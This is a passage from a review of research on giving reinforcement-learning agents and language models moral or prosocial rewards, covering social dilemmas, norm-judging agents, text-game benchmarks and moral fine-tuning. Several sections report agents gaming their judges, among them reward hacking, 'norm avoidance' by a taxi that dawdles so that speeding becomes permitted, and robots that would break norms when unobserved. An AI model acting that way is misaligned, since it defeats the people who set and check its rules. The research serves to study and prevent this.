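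They tested this in a grid world where agents have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. With c₂ at 0, the first agent left with the key, so the next could not make its box. With a small positive c₂, the first agent put the key back on its way out. With a large c₂, it also carried extra materials to the factory, although the next agent could have fetched them with the same effort or less.

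For agents that act at the same time, they add a share of the other's reward at every move instead. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and c₁ is 1:

| c₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

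The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90 points, so it returns the key once its weight on the other's welfare exceeds 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the other can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. In this example, a very small weight is enough to produce most of the benefit.

The end-of-task version can also give the agent a reason never to finish. If the others can expect only losses, the agent can postpone its share of those losses by continuing the task, as the robot with a restraining bolt did by waiting outside the ward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every move brings the agent a penalty, and the agent can always reach an end.

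### Moral agents against selfish ones

These proposals all mix the agent's own reward with someone else's. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead replaced the agent's reward with a moral one, so that its own payoff counts only where the moral formula includes it. They defined five moral agents:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
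|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Rule-based | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half equality and half kindness, on the same scale |

Tennant and colleagues had each agent play 10,000 rounds against every type, including a selfish agent that learned from its own payoff, and repeated each pairing 100 times. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The utilitarian, rule-based, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another. They also cooperated with the selfish agent, which exploited them in 100% of runs.

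The equality agent avoided exploitation by defecting whenever it met the selfish agent. Its reward is 1 for both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to prefer the better outcome. Two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, since the agent gradually moved towards full cooperation in longer runs.

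Selfish agents exploited others less often in games that give them some reason to cooperate. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, they exploited the four cooperative types in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players, they did so in at most 43% of runs.

The rule-based agent's norm does not require it to cooperate with a defector. After the opponent has defected, cooperating and defecting both score 0, and the agent's own payoff does not break the tie because it is not part of the reward. The total exploitation therefore probably reflects how the program breaks ties. If the agent had also received its payoff, as in the example with the penalty p, it would have had a reason to defect against a defector. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral rewards as a next step. Researchers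 have since used similar moral rewards to train language models.

### Egoism as one principle among four

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, present a method called PriENE, which does mix them. It treats egoism, the pursuit of the best outcome for oneself, as one ethical principle beside three others. Utilitarianism looks at the total well-being of the group, maximin at the well-being of its worst-off member, and egalitarianism at how far each member is from the average. After each action, the agent checks whether the group has become better or worse by each of these three standards and gives itself a positive, negative or neutral score for each. F is the average of the three scores, and the agent learns from

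r′ = r + F

where r is its ordinary reward, which represents egoism.

Suppose the scores are +1, −1 and 0, and an action changes the well-being of three agents from 10, 5 and 5 to 20, 5 and 4. The total rises, but the worst-off agent loses and inequality grows, so F = (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. If the action also earns the agent 1 point, r′ is 2/3 and the action still looks attractive. The influence of the three moral principles therefore depends on the size of the task rewards, as it did with the ethical weight. The scores also don't reflect the size of each change, so a tiny loss to the worst-off agent counts as much as a disastrous one.

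Woodgate and Ajmeri tested the method in a world where each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another. Each of the 1,000 episodes lasted until all the agents had died or 200 steps had passed. These are the averages for societies in which every agent followed the same principle:

| Measure | Egoism | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
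|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini index) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries held by one agent | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries held by one agent | 35.48 | 42.9 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.0 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Episode length in steps | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.2 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that PriENE outperformed each single-principle society on the measure that principle targets. It had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a better-off poorest member than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian society. But the egalitarian society did best for its poorest member, and the maximin society had the highest total. The results are preliminary means with no measure of spread, so leads such as 0.37 against 0.38 may be noise. PriENE's clearer advantage is that it came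 first or second on every measure except the most berries held by one agent, while each single-principle society did poorly on at least one of the other measures. For example, the poorest member of the maximin society was barely better off than under egoism.

### Exploitation by selfish agents

Whether the exploited agents in Tennant and colleagues' experiment failed depends on whether they are judged by the total payoff or by their own. When a selfish agent exploits the utilitarian one, their payoffs add up to 5, whereas two defectors get only 4 between them. The utilitarian agent is therefore maximising the total, which is what it is rewarded for. But it earns its owner 1 point per round, while a selfish agent would earn 2, so the owner has a reason to replace it with a selfish one.

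Conditional rewards offer some protection against exploitation. With enough guilt or a large enough penalty on top of its own payoff, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors. However, two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection. Guilt may also fail to protect an agent in a larger group. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are quite exploitable, since cooperation required the whole group to have guilt. An agent in Clean Up can earn less than a free-rider and more than a cleaner at the same time. If guilt towards the cleaner makes it help clean the river, the free-rider benefits too.

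Agents may also be able to avoid exploiters. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let 16 agents choose their partners after seeing everyone's last move. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types, including antisocial types rewarded for aggression or inequality. Some kinds of moral agent steered selfish ones towards more cooperative behaviour.

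Selfish agents can learn to cooperate even when no moral agents are present. Tennant and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which partner choice alone was enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that purely selfish learners can avoid permanent mutual defection if they learn at different speeds. These results weaken the case for giving agents moral rewards when they are equals who meet repeatedly. But they are little help to the patient in the corridor, who can't retaliate or choose a different robot.

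### Measuring another's welfare

Swapping places works only to the extent that the other wants what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. They suggest either projecting only negative rewards, since physical damage is bad for most bodies, or learning what the other wants. *EMOTE* (2023) moves toward the second option by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the other's reward and training the agent on a weighted average of that reward and its own.

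Mohamed and colleagues tested agents that learned a model of their own reward and used it to estimate others' rewards from their behavior. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, these estimates were inaccurate for some agents. The poorest agent still ended up better off than under methods with access to the true rewards, and total reward was similar. But no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. The experiment shows that a rough estimate of others' rewards can support cooperation, but it doesn't show that agents respond to differences in what others want.

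Even if an agent knows the other's reward exactly, how much that reward counts depends on the units it is measured in. If the other player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were twice as large, a share of 1/3 would be enough to make cooperation dominant, even if nothing about the other's situation had changed. The agent gives more consideration to anyone whose welfare is recorded in larger numbers. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this as a classic philosophical problem. A designer could correct for it with a separate caring coefficient for each person, but they admit that suitable values may be hard to find. They also leave open how to obtain realistic value functions for other people.

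### Harming one person for a larger sum

An agent rewarded for total welfare will harm one person if others gain more in total. For example, it will choose an action that takes 9 points from one person and gives five others 2 points each, because the sum rises by 1. Tennant and colleagues note that philosophers have criticised consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, for permitting the exploitation of a few for the good of the majority. The agents that cleaned the river and got no apples are a mild example.

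Penalising inequality is only a partial remedy, because an agent can also reduce inequality by making the better-off worse off. Hughes and colleagues observed this in a small game where one player had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternative ways for the agent to count other people's prospects. One uses only the lowest V(s′), so the agent considers only whoever would be worst off. The other replaces each V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving someone worse off than at the start and gains nothing for leaving anyone better off. If each V stands for a different person, benefits to five people can no longer offset harm to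 a sixth, but the agent's own reward still can if c₂ is too small.

They illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with. An agent that maximises the others' average prospects moves the doll closer to most of them, and one that considers the worst case moves it to shorten the longest walk. An agent that follows the rule against harm leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. The rest then don't get a shorter walk, however small that one agent's loss would have been.

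## Who judges the agent, and how does the verdict join its own reward?

In most of the methods described so far, the designer builds the moral assessment into the learning process as a penalty table, a formula or a set of demonstrations. Other designs leave it to a *judge*, a person, program or other agent that scores the learner's actions from outside. Neufeld's theorem prover is one example. A designer can replace such a judge, or add another, without rebuilding the learner. But the learner usually needs the verdict as a number, and the method of conversion affects what the learner does.

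### Judging agents in an energy grid

Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, separate the agents that learn from the agents that judge. They test this in a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network whose members both produce and consume power. Each learner manages a household, an office or a school. At every step it sets how much energy to consume from the local grid, take from its own storage, store, give away, buy and sell. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023), which uses the same kind of simulation, explains that buying matters morally because the national grid draws on more polluting sources than the local hydropower plant.

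There are four judges, each responsible for one moral value:

- Security of supply: a building should improve its own comfort.
- Affordability: it should not pay too much.
- Inclusiveness: comfort should be similar across buildings.
- Environmental sustainability: buildings should avoid exchanges with the national grid.

After each action, every judge receives the six quantities and a description of the context, applies the rules for its value, and returns "moral", "immoral" or "neutral". The program converts each verdict into a number and combines the four numbers into the learner's reward.

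This reward has no separate term for the agent's own task. The building's own interests, comfort and cost, are two of the four moral values. If the judges have equal weight, a building that looks after its own comfort and budget while neglecting its neighbours and the environment scores as well as one that does the reverse. The single score therefore can't distinguish moral behaviour from selfish behaviour.

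Chaput and colleagues varied the size of the grid and compared daily with annual data. In some runs all four judges were present throughout, and in others the researchers added or removed judges during the run. They report that the learners adapted to the judges' rules, including when the rules changed, and Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) report the same in a later journal article. They concede that nothing guarantees compliance. The judges may also need extensive data about each building, which is a privacy problem when the building is someone's home.

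### Arguments for and against an action

*Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022) presents two versions of the judges. LAJIMA uses logical rules, and AJAR uses arguments that can defeat one another. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of AJAR's developers, explains how AJAR works.

Each AJAR judge has a list of arguments about its moral value. An argument may count for the action, against it or neither way, and it may attack other arguments. After each move, the judge selects the arguments that apply in the new state and works out which of them survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if other surviving arguments defeat everything that does. In the version Alcaraz gives, the judge then counts the surviving arguments on each side:

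score = pros / (pros + cons)

If no argument survives on either side, the score is 1/2. For environmental sustainability, "high gas emissions" counts against the action, and the score is 0 if no other argument applies. If "not often activated" also applies, it attacks "high gas emissions" and removes it. No argument then remains on either side, so the score is 1/2.

This formula does not account for how serious each argument is. A catastrophe and a slight inconvenience each count as one argument against. When there are no arguments against, one argument in favour scores as well as five. The designer must also choose a function to combine the judges' scores with the task reward. Alcaraz calls this step of his own framework largely arbitrary.

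The neutral score can cause the same trouble as the bonus in a restraining bolt. Suppose such a judge supervises the hospital robot from the first section, giving 0 for pushing patients aside and 1/2 for any other move. The designer multiplies this score by w and adds it to the delivery reward. With γ = 0.9, the robot's options are worth:

- Short route: 9 + 0.5w
- Long route: 8.1 + 1.355w
- Waiting at the dock forever: 5w

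The robot pushes patients if w is below about 1.05 and never leaves the dock if w is above about 2.2. A neutral score of 0 and a negative score for pushing would avoid this. The problem does not show up in the energy grid because that task has no end, so an agent cannot gain by putting it off.

Chaput considers argumentation very effective against reward hacking, where a learner earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. If a building earned praise for giving energy away while buying the same amount back, the designer could add an argument that defeats the praise, but only after someone noticed the trick.

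### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's thesis combines AJAR with two other systems to form π-NoCCHIO. It takes a separate count of violations from Neufeld's norm-guided agent, and *avatars* from Jiminy, a moral adviser. Avatars are sets of rules and arguments that represent stakeholders such as a taxi company or the police.

The norms come from people, or from another program that extracts them from data. The avatars supply the exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions. Writing these exceptions by hand takes a lot of work, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts them from records of behaviour. ARIA can learn when a norm does not apply, but somebody has to supply the norm.

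After each move, the judge goes through the norms one at a time:

1. Each avatar puts forward the arguments that apply in the new state.
2. The judge merges them into one network of attacks.
3. It works out whether the norm survives. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides which one prevails.
4. It returns −1 if the agent has broken a norm that survives, and 0 otherwise.

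In the thesis's example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. A norm forbids this. The company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which would excuse it, but the police avatar replies that there is parking nearby. This defeats the excuse, so the norm applies again and the taxi receives −1.

The agent does not add this −1 to its own reward. Like Neufeld's agent under strict priority, it keeps a separate table of expected violations and consults it before the table of expected reward. Suppose the taxi is about to collect a customer where the speed limit is 50 km/h:

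| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h, the more rewarding of the two options that violate no norm. For tasks that end, Alcaraz advises against discounting violations, so that one far in the future counts as much as one now. This avoids the problem with Neufeld and colleagues' discounted counts.

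Alcaraz also proposes a tolerance, δ, to make strict priority less rigid. With δ = 0.3, the agent may choose an action that adds at most 0.3 expected violations if it brings more reward. The tolerance applies separately to each decision, so ten decisions within this limit could together add three expected violations.

The tests use a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses points for taking time. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger waits on the road, and another can be collected at a parking space for 5 points less. The highest reward possible without a violation is 79. During two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agents quickly learned to avoid violations and came close to the best reward. Other versions add a shortcut over the pavement and a human operator who sometimes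 reimposes the speed limit when an exception would have lifted it.

Both agents in these tests use the same judge and differ only in whether they have a tolerance, so the comparison can't show whether arguing over exceptions produces better behaviour than an ordinary list of penalties.

### A community as judge

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents punish one another instead of relying on a designated judge. Every agent can see every punishment, though each learns separately. Each agent uses these sanctions to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and has a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues found that social norms emerged among such agents, and investigated when this helps a group achieve better outcomes. They suggest the method for settings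 where agents cannot or should not share their rewards or policies, since sanctions may then be the only public signal.

An agent loses reward when the group punishes it, and satisfies its built-in motive to join in when it punishes in line with the group's verdict. Without that motive, agents would have little reason to enforce a norm, because punishing someone often lowers the punisher's own reward while everyone shares the benefit, as with cleaning the river in Clean Up. But the same motive leads agents to enforce any norm, good or bad, once enough others enforce it.

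*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied such enforcement in a foraging game with poisonous berries. The poison takes effect only after the agent has done other things, so it is hard to learn which action caused the harm. When other agents punish it for eating the berries, the penalty comes much sooner. The agents benefited from this taboo, much as Hughes and colleagues' agents did from guilt and envy.

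Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. With this "silly rule", agents learned to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more stably, probably because a second taboo gave them more violations to punish and more chances to learn that violations bring punishment. Outcomes improved in the middle stages of learning. The experiment therefore supports using arbitrary rules to help agents learn enforcement, but gives little reason to keep the rules afterwards.

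The harmless berry also shows a limit of learning from sanctions. If agents punish eating either berry, a classifier trained on those punishments will classify eating either one as a violation. Identifying which taboo prevents harm would require some other source of information.

### Deterrence, habit and internalised norms

An agent may leave the poisonous berries alone to avoid punishment or because it values obeying the taboo. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) offers a way to separate such explanations of human behavior. It places the main theories within reinforcement learning and distinguishes them by which variable in a person's decision a norm might alter.

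Under *deterrence*, the norm changes what the agent expects to happen, because others will punish a breach. If the agent has *internalised* the norm, the norm has changed the reward itself, so a breach lowers the agent's reward even when nobody responds. Compliance can also be a habit, where past punishments have lowered the stored value of an action and the agent no longer works out the consequences. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* similarly distinguishes incentives from internalised rules. An inner state motivates the person in both cases, but with an incentivised norm that state responds more directly to the incentive than to the rule.

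Suppose staff fine the hospital robot 5 points whenever they see it push patients aside. If it can tell that nobody is watching, the short route is again worth 9 and the long one 8.1, so a robot deterred only by the fine pushes. If it knows only the probability p that someone will see it, the short route is worth 0.9 × (10 − 5p), and it goes round whenever p is above 0.2. A robot whose own reward function deducts the 5 points goes round in every case. Unobserved behaviour therefore may not distinguish the two robots unless they can tell that they are unobserved.

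Ending the fines is a second test, but habit complicates it. After a robot has learned from the fines, its table still gives the short route a low value of 4.5. It keeps going round, and can only learn that the fines have ended when it happens to try the corridor. With the learning rate of 0.5 from the first section, the value for the short route stays at 4.5 after the first unpunished trip, then rises to 5.6, 6.8, 7.6 and 8.2. After the fifth trip it exceeds 8.1, and the robot goes back to pushing patients. If training has stopped and the table no longer changes, the robot will keep going round indefinitely, even though it has no internal reward for compliance.

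| Source of compliance | Agent can tell it is unobserved | Just after sanctions end | After further learning without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment | Breaks the norm | Breaks it once it knows they have ended | Breaks the norm |
| Habit | Obeys, unless it learned a separate value for unobserved situations | Obeys | Breaks the norm |
| Internal reward | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

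A larger temptation is a poor test, because it shows how large the penalty is but not where it comes from.

Researchers have studied people under time pressure because habits act faster than calculation. Morris and Cushman discuss experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly. This could mean that following norms is intuitive, or only that people are more generous when rushed. People also retaliate more under time pressure, which favours the first reading, but Morris and Cushman leave the question open. They point out that an ideal experiment would also vary whether the norm is present, and that researchers often haven't run it.

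By these tests, π-NoCCHIO's compliance after training resembles a habit. Alcaraz notes that the agent no longer needs the avatars once it has learned, because it keeps its table of expected violations. If it went on learning without a judge, every move would return 0 violations, and the expected violations in the table would gradually fall toward 0. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents carry their classifier with them, but it serves an internal motive to punish others, so their own obedience could still depend on the threat of punishment. Whether an internal reward would make compliance morally better is a separate philosophical question.

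### Combining verdicts and giving reasons

A single combined reward hides disagreement among judges. If two of the four judges in the energy grid approve of an action and two object, the average can be the same as when all four are neutral. Chaput therefore gave the learner a separate reward for each moral value, so that it can recognise dilemmas in which it cannot satisfy every value. The learner then offers the user several compromises and learns which one the user prefers in that kind of situation. The preference may differ between summer and winter, for example. Chaput tested this with invented user profiles.

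This partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to a fixed ranking. But it lets users settle conflicts in which they have a stake. When a household's comfort conflicts with equal access for its neighbours, the household decides, and its self-interest may return as a "preference" among moral values.

Alcaraz's judge combines arguments before reaching a verdict. He prefers this to a vote because one stakeholder may know something that would change the others' minds. Suppose three stakeholders assess the taxi that stopped on the road, and only the police avatar has the information about the car park. In a vote, the other two would excuse the taxi. In the merged network, the police argument defeats their excuse. But one false or irrelevant argument can also overturn a verdict that everyone else would have reached.

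π-NoCCHIO's agent receives a −1 when it breaks a norm, but in the basic version this signal does not identify which norm. Alcaraz suggests a separate signal for each norm as an option. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) go further in *Acting for the Right Reasons* by giving the agent a set of moral reasons and an order among them, from which it derives its obligations. These obligations filter its actions, so the verdict never enters the reward.

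*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines the judge in such a system as a function that takes the state, the facts that hold in it and the agent's action. If the agent has violated an obligation, the judge returns the obligation and the fact that gives rise to it. Otherwise it returns nothing. A person can easily act as the judge. If the hospital robot drives past a patient who has fallen, a nurse could respond with "help" and "a patient has fallen". The robot adds this to its reasons, and its moral reasoning then agrees with the correction whenever the same morally relevant facts hold.

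A numerical penalty offers no such guarantee, and a learner may need many penalties to find out what they have in common. But if the nurse gives the wrong reason, the robot will also apply that reason in every matching situation until someone corrects it. The judge's silence is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the action was acceptable or that nobody noticed the violation.

### Who checks the judge?

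Chaput and colleagues argue that people without technical expertise can understand judging agents more easily than numerical rewards, and that the judges can represent stakeholders or regulators. An expert who disagrees with a verdict can look up the rule behind it. This is harder when the judge is a language model, as is increasingly common. But the rules show only what the judge will reward, and the learner may still earn that reward in a way nobody expected.

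Openness can also make the judge less reliable. Alcaraz warns that a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works, and that stakeholders may contribute as few arguments as possible if those arguments become public. He proposes removing the avatars before the system goes into use and reconnecting them after an accident, so that investigators can reconstruct which norms applied. This would show whether the agent broke a norm but give only hints about why it chose the action.

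Some of the judge's defaults have moral consequences too. If the arguments about a norm end in a deadlock that the ranking of stakeholders cannot break, π-NoCCHIO treats the norm as defeated and records no violation. This may be acceptable for a parking norm, but a designer might want the opposite default for a norm that protects people from injury. An operator can also switch norms on or off while the system is running, which helps when the judge has missed something but gives an attacker a way to tamper with the norms. Alcaraz suggests protecting the most sensitive norms from such changes.

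Even a judge that applies every rule correctly can be exploited. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking. If a taxi may exceed the speed limit when its passenger is late, it could dawdle until the passenger is late and then speed. The judge would find no violation, because the exception applies. Alcaraz rejects the reply that designers should write better norms, because conceptual flaws have often gone unnoticed in computer science. He tests several countermeasures in small artificial tasks, which differ in whether the agent or an outside event lifts the norm, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal by complying. These differences matter because a countermeasure should stop a taxi from dawdling without penalising one delayed by a traffic jam.

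## What changes when the agent is a language model?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is what the model writes next, and the model then receives a reward. Many models can also run programs and use websites, so what they write can have real effects.

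The reward comes from two kinds of score. A computer can check the results of some tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Conduct, such as honesty, usually has no such check, so developers rely on judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward.

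The task score corresponds to the individual reward, and the judged score takes the place of the ethical one, though it is not purely moral. A person may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, more polite or more decent, and the reward model learns a single score that combines these reasons, much as the inferred reward in the Pac-Man experiment mixed sparing ghosts with winning. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, object that values learned this way remain implicit and depend on who the raters are.

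### Text games with two scores

Researchers first scored self-interest and norm compliance separately in text adventures, where the player reads a description and types what to do. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues spent six months marking the morally relevant events in 25 such games, which had over 400,000 lines of source code. They rated the severity of murder as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. The games' own points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert-written walkthroughs were immoral.

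Their agent uses one language model to suggest actions and a network trained by Q-learning to value them. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, scores how immoral each suggestion is. If the score for an action is above a threshold, the agent uses a corrected value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10

The deduction is large enough to work as a ban, so this is close to the filters described earlier. The averages over all 25 games were:

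| Agent | Immorality per game | Available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Correction by the moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Correction by the games' own moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, apparently by dividing the difference by the lower figure.) The reduction began at the start of training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties has to misbehave before it can improve. Most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes, since replacing its labels with correct ones removed nearly all of it. The classifier reads only the command, so it labels taking a lamp the same way whether or not the lamp belongs to someone.

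Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the correction does not sacrifice performance, but their agents earned less than 4% of the points. The experts avoided most unnecessary wrongdoing and still had an immorality score of 14.12, so an agent able to finish the games would probably have to give up points to behave well.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. With correct labels, this left immorality at 1.26, about ten times the level under the correction to the values. But that correction deducted 10, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the penalty. They point out that penalizing the reward has its own advantage, because the penalty can depend on what the action led to.

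### What good conduct costs in MACHIAVELLI

The trade-off became visible in MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player picks from listed options, and labels record violations such as killing and deception, harm to other characters, and the pursuit of power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several agents on ten of the games. Points are a percentage of those available, and an agent that chooses at random scores 100 for each kind of violation:

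| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Policy shaping, λ = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Policy shaping, λ = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Language model with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |

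The agent trained for points behaved much worse than chance. The artificial conscience, which corrects the action values during training as in Jiminy Cricket, reduced violations by about a third and points by about 7%.

Mujtaba and colleagues instead leave the trained agent unchanged and correct each choice as it acts, a method they call test-time policy shaping. They turn the agent's action values into probabilities, P_task, and a moral classifier's scores into a second set, P_moral. The agent then draws its action from a mixture:

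π(a) = (1 − λ) P_task(a) + λ P_moral(a)

As in the Pac-Man experiment, λ is the share given to the moral side. Suppose the agent would kill a guard 90% of the time without the classifier, and the classifier's distribution gives killing a probability of 5%. With λ = 0.5, the agent still kills the guard 47.5% of the time. An action that the task strongly favours remains likely unless λ is close to 1.

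With λ = 1, the agent ignores its task training and earns no more points than random play. With λ = 0.5, it loses almost half its points and commits only slightly fewer violations in total than the agent trained with the artificial conscience. Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as superior in alignment, which is true for individual types of violation such as deception. But training with the conscience seems to offer a better trade-off between points and total violations.

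The newer method is more flexible because each shaped agent steers away from one chosen violation, and a user can change the target or λ without retraining. A user can also reverse the method, as Mujtaba and colleagues did to undo much of what the artificial conscience had taught. As a side effect of steering, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative.

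The language model in the table is LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters, a small model from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested stronger models in repeated games where a stated moral norm conflicted with the payoffs. The models often failed to follow the norm, particularly when following it lowered their payoffs. Describing the moral side of a situation to a model therefore does not replace giving that side weight in training.

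### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant and colleagues had already given moral rewards to simple learning agents. In the 2025 paper they used similar rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt listed these payoffs and the previous moves, and labeled the options "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply recall what people write about the game.

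They compared four rewards:

| Reward | Points for each answer | Best choice in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Game | The model's own payoff | Defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Cooperate with a cooperator; no preference after a defection |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | Cooperate |
| Game and deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the same norm | Cooperate with a cooperator; defect after a defection |

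The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted words. Tennant and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation, adding an extra penalty for moving too far from the original model's way of writing. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, and they repeated every experiment five times.

The main opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Under the game reward, the model learned to defect, even though steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. The training probably scored each answer separately, so the retaliation in the next round did not lower the score for defecting.

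The deontological model learned to follow its norm almost perfectly, and the utilitarian one reached mutual cooperation. The model with the combined reward defected about half the time but learned not to defect against cooperators. It could therefore pursue its own payoff within the norm, unlike the earlier rule-based agents. When two language models trained against each other, the utilitarian and combined versions defected slightly more.

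Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness. They trained it on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. By the end it cooperated more than before, though less than models trained on the moral reward throughout. In later tests, it played similarly to those models. The goal stated in the prompt is to achieve the highest possible score in points, so the moral training in effect taught the model to override that goal.

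### Transfer to other games

A moral reward is more useful if what the model learns carries over to new situations. Tennant and colleagues tested their models in four other two-player games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. They measured "moral regret", the gap between the moral reward the model earned and the highest available.

The deontological norm transferred well, with very little regret in any game. The utilitarian model did worse where coordination mattered. In one game, both players had to defect to produce the highest total, but the model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used for training, cooperating also maximises the total, so the model could follow either rule and act the same way. It had learned the simpler rule, which was to cooperate.

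The model had also learned to respond to the action names themselves, and it could not adjust when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". Fine-tuned models also repeated their trained response patterns in unrelated prompts that contained the same two words, especially prompts that mentioned a game.

An and Du (2025) argue in *MoralReason* that the test games resemble the training game too closely to establish real generalisation, and that the reward ignores the model's reasoning. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to work out what utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics would each recommend in 680 everyday dilemmas on which people disagree. They then trained Qwen-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, rewarding it both for choosing the action that a given theory recommended and for reasoning in the style of that theory.

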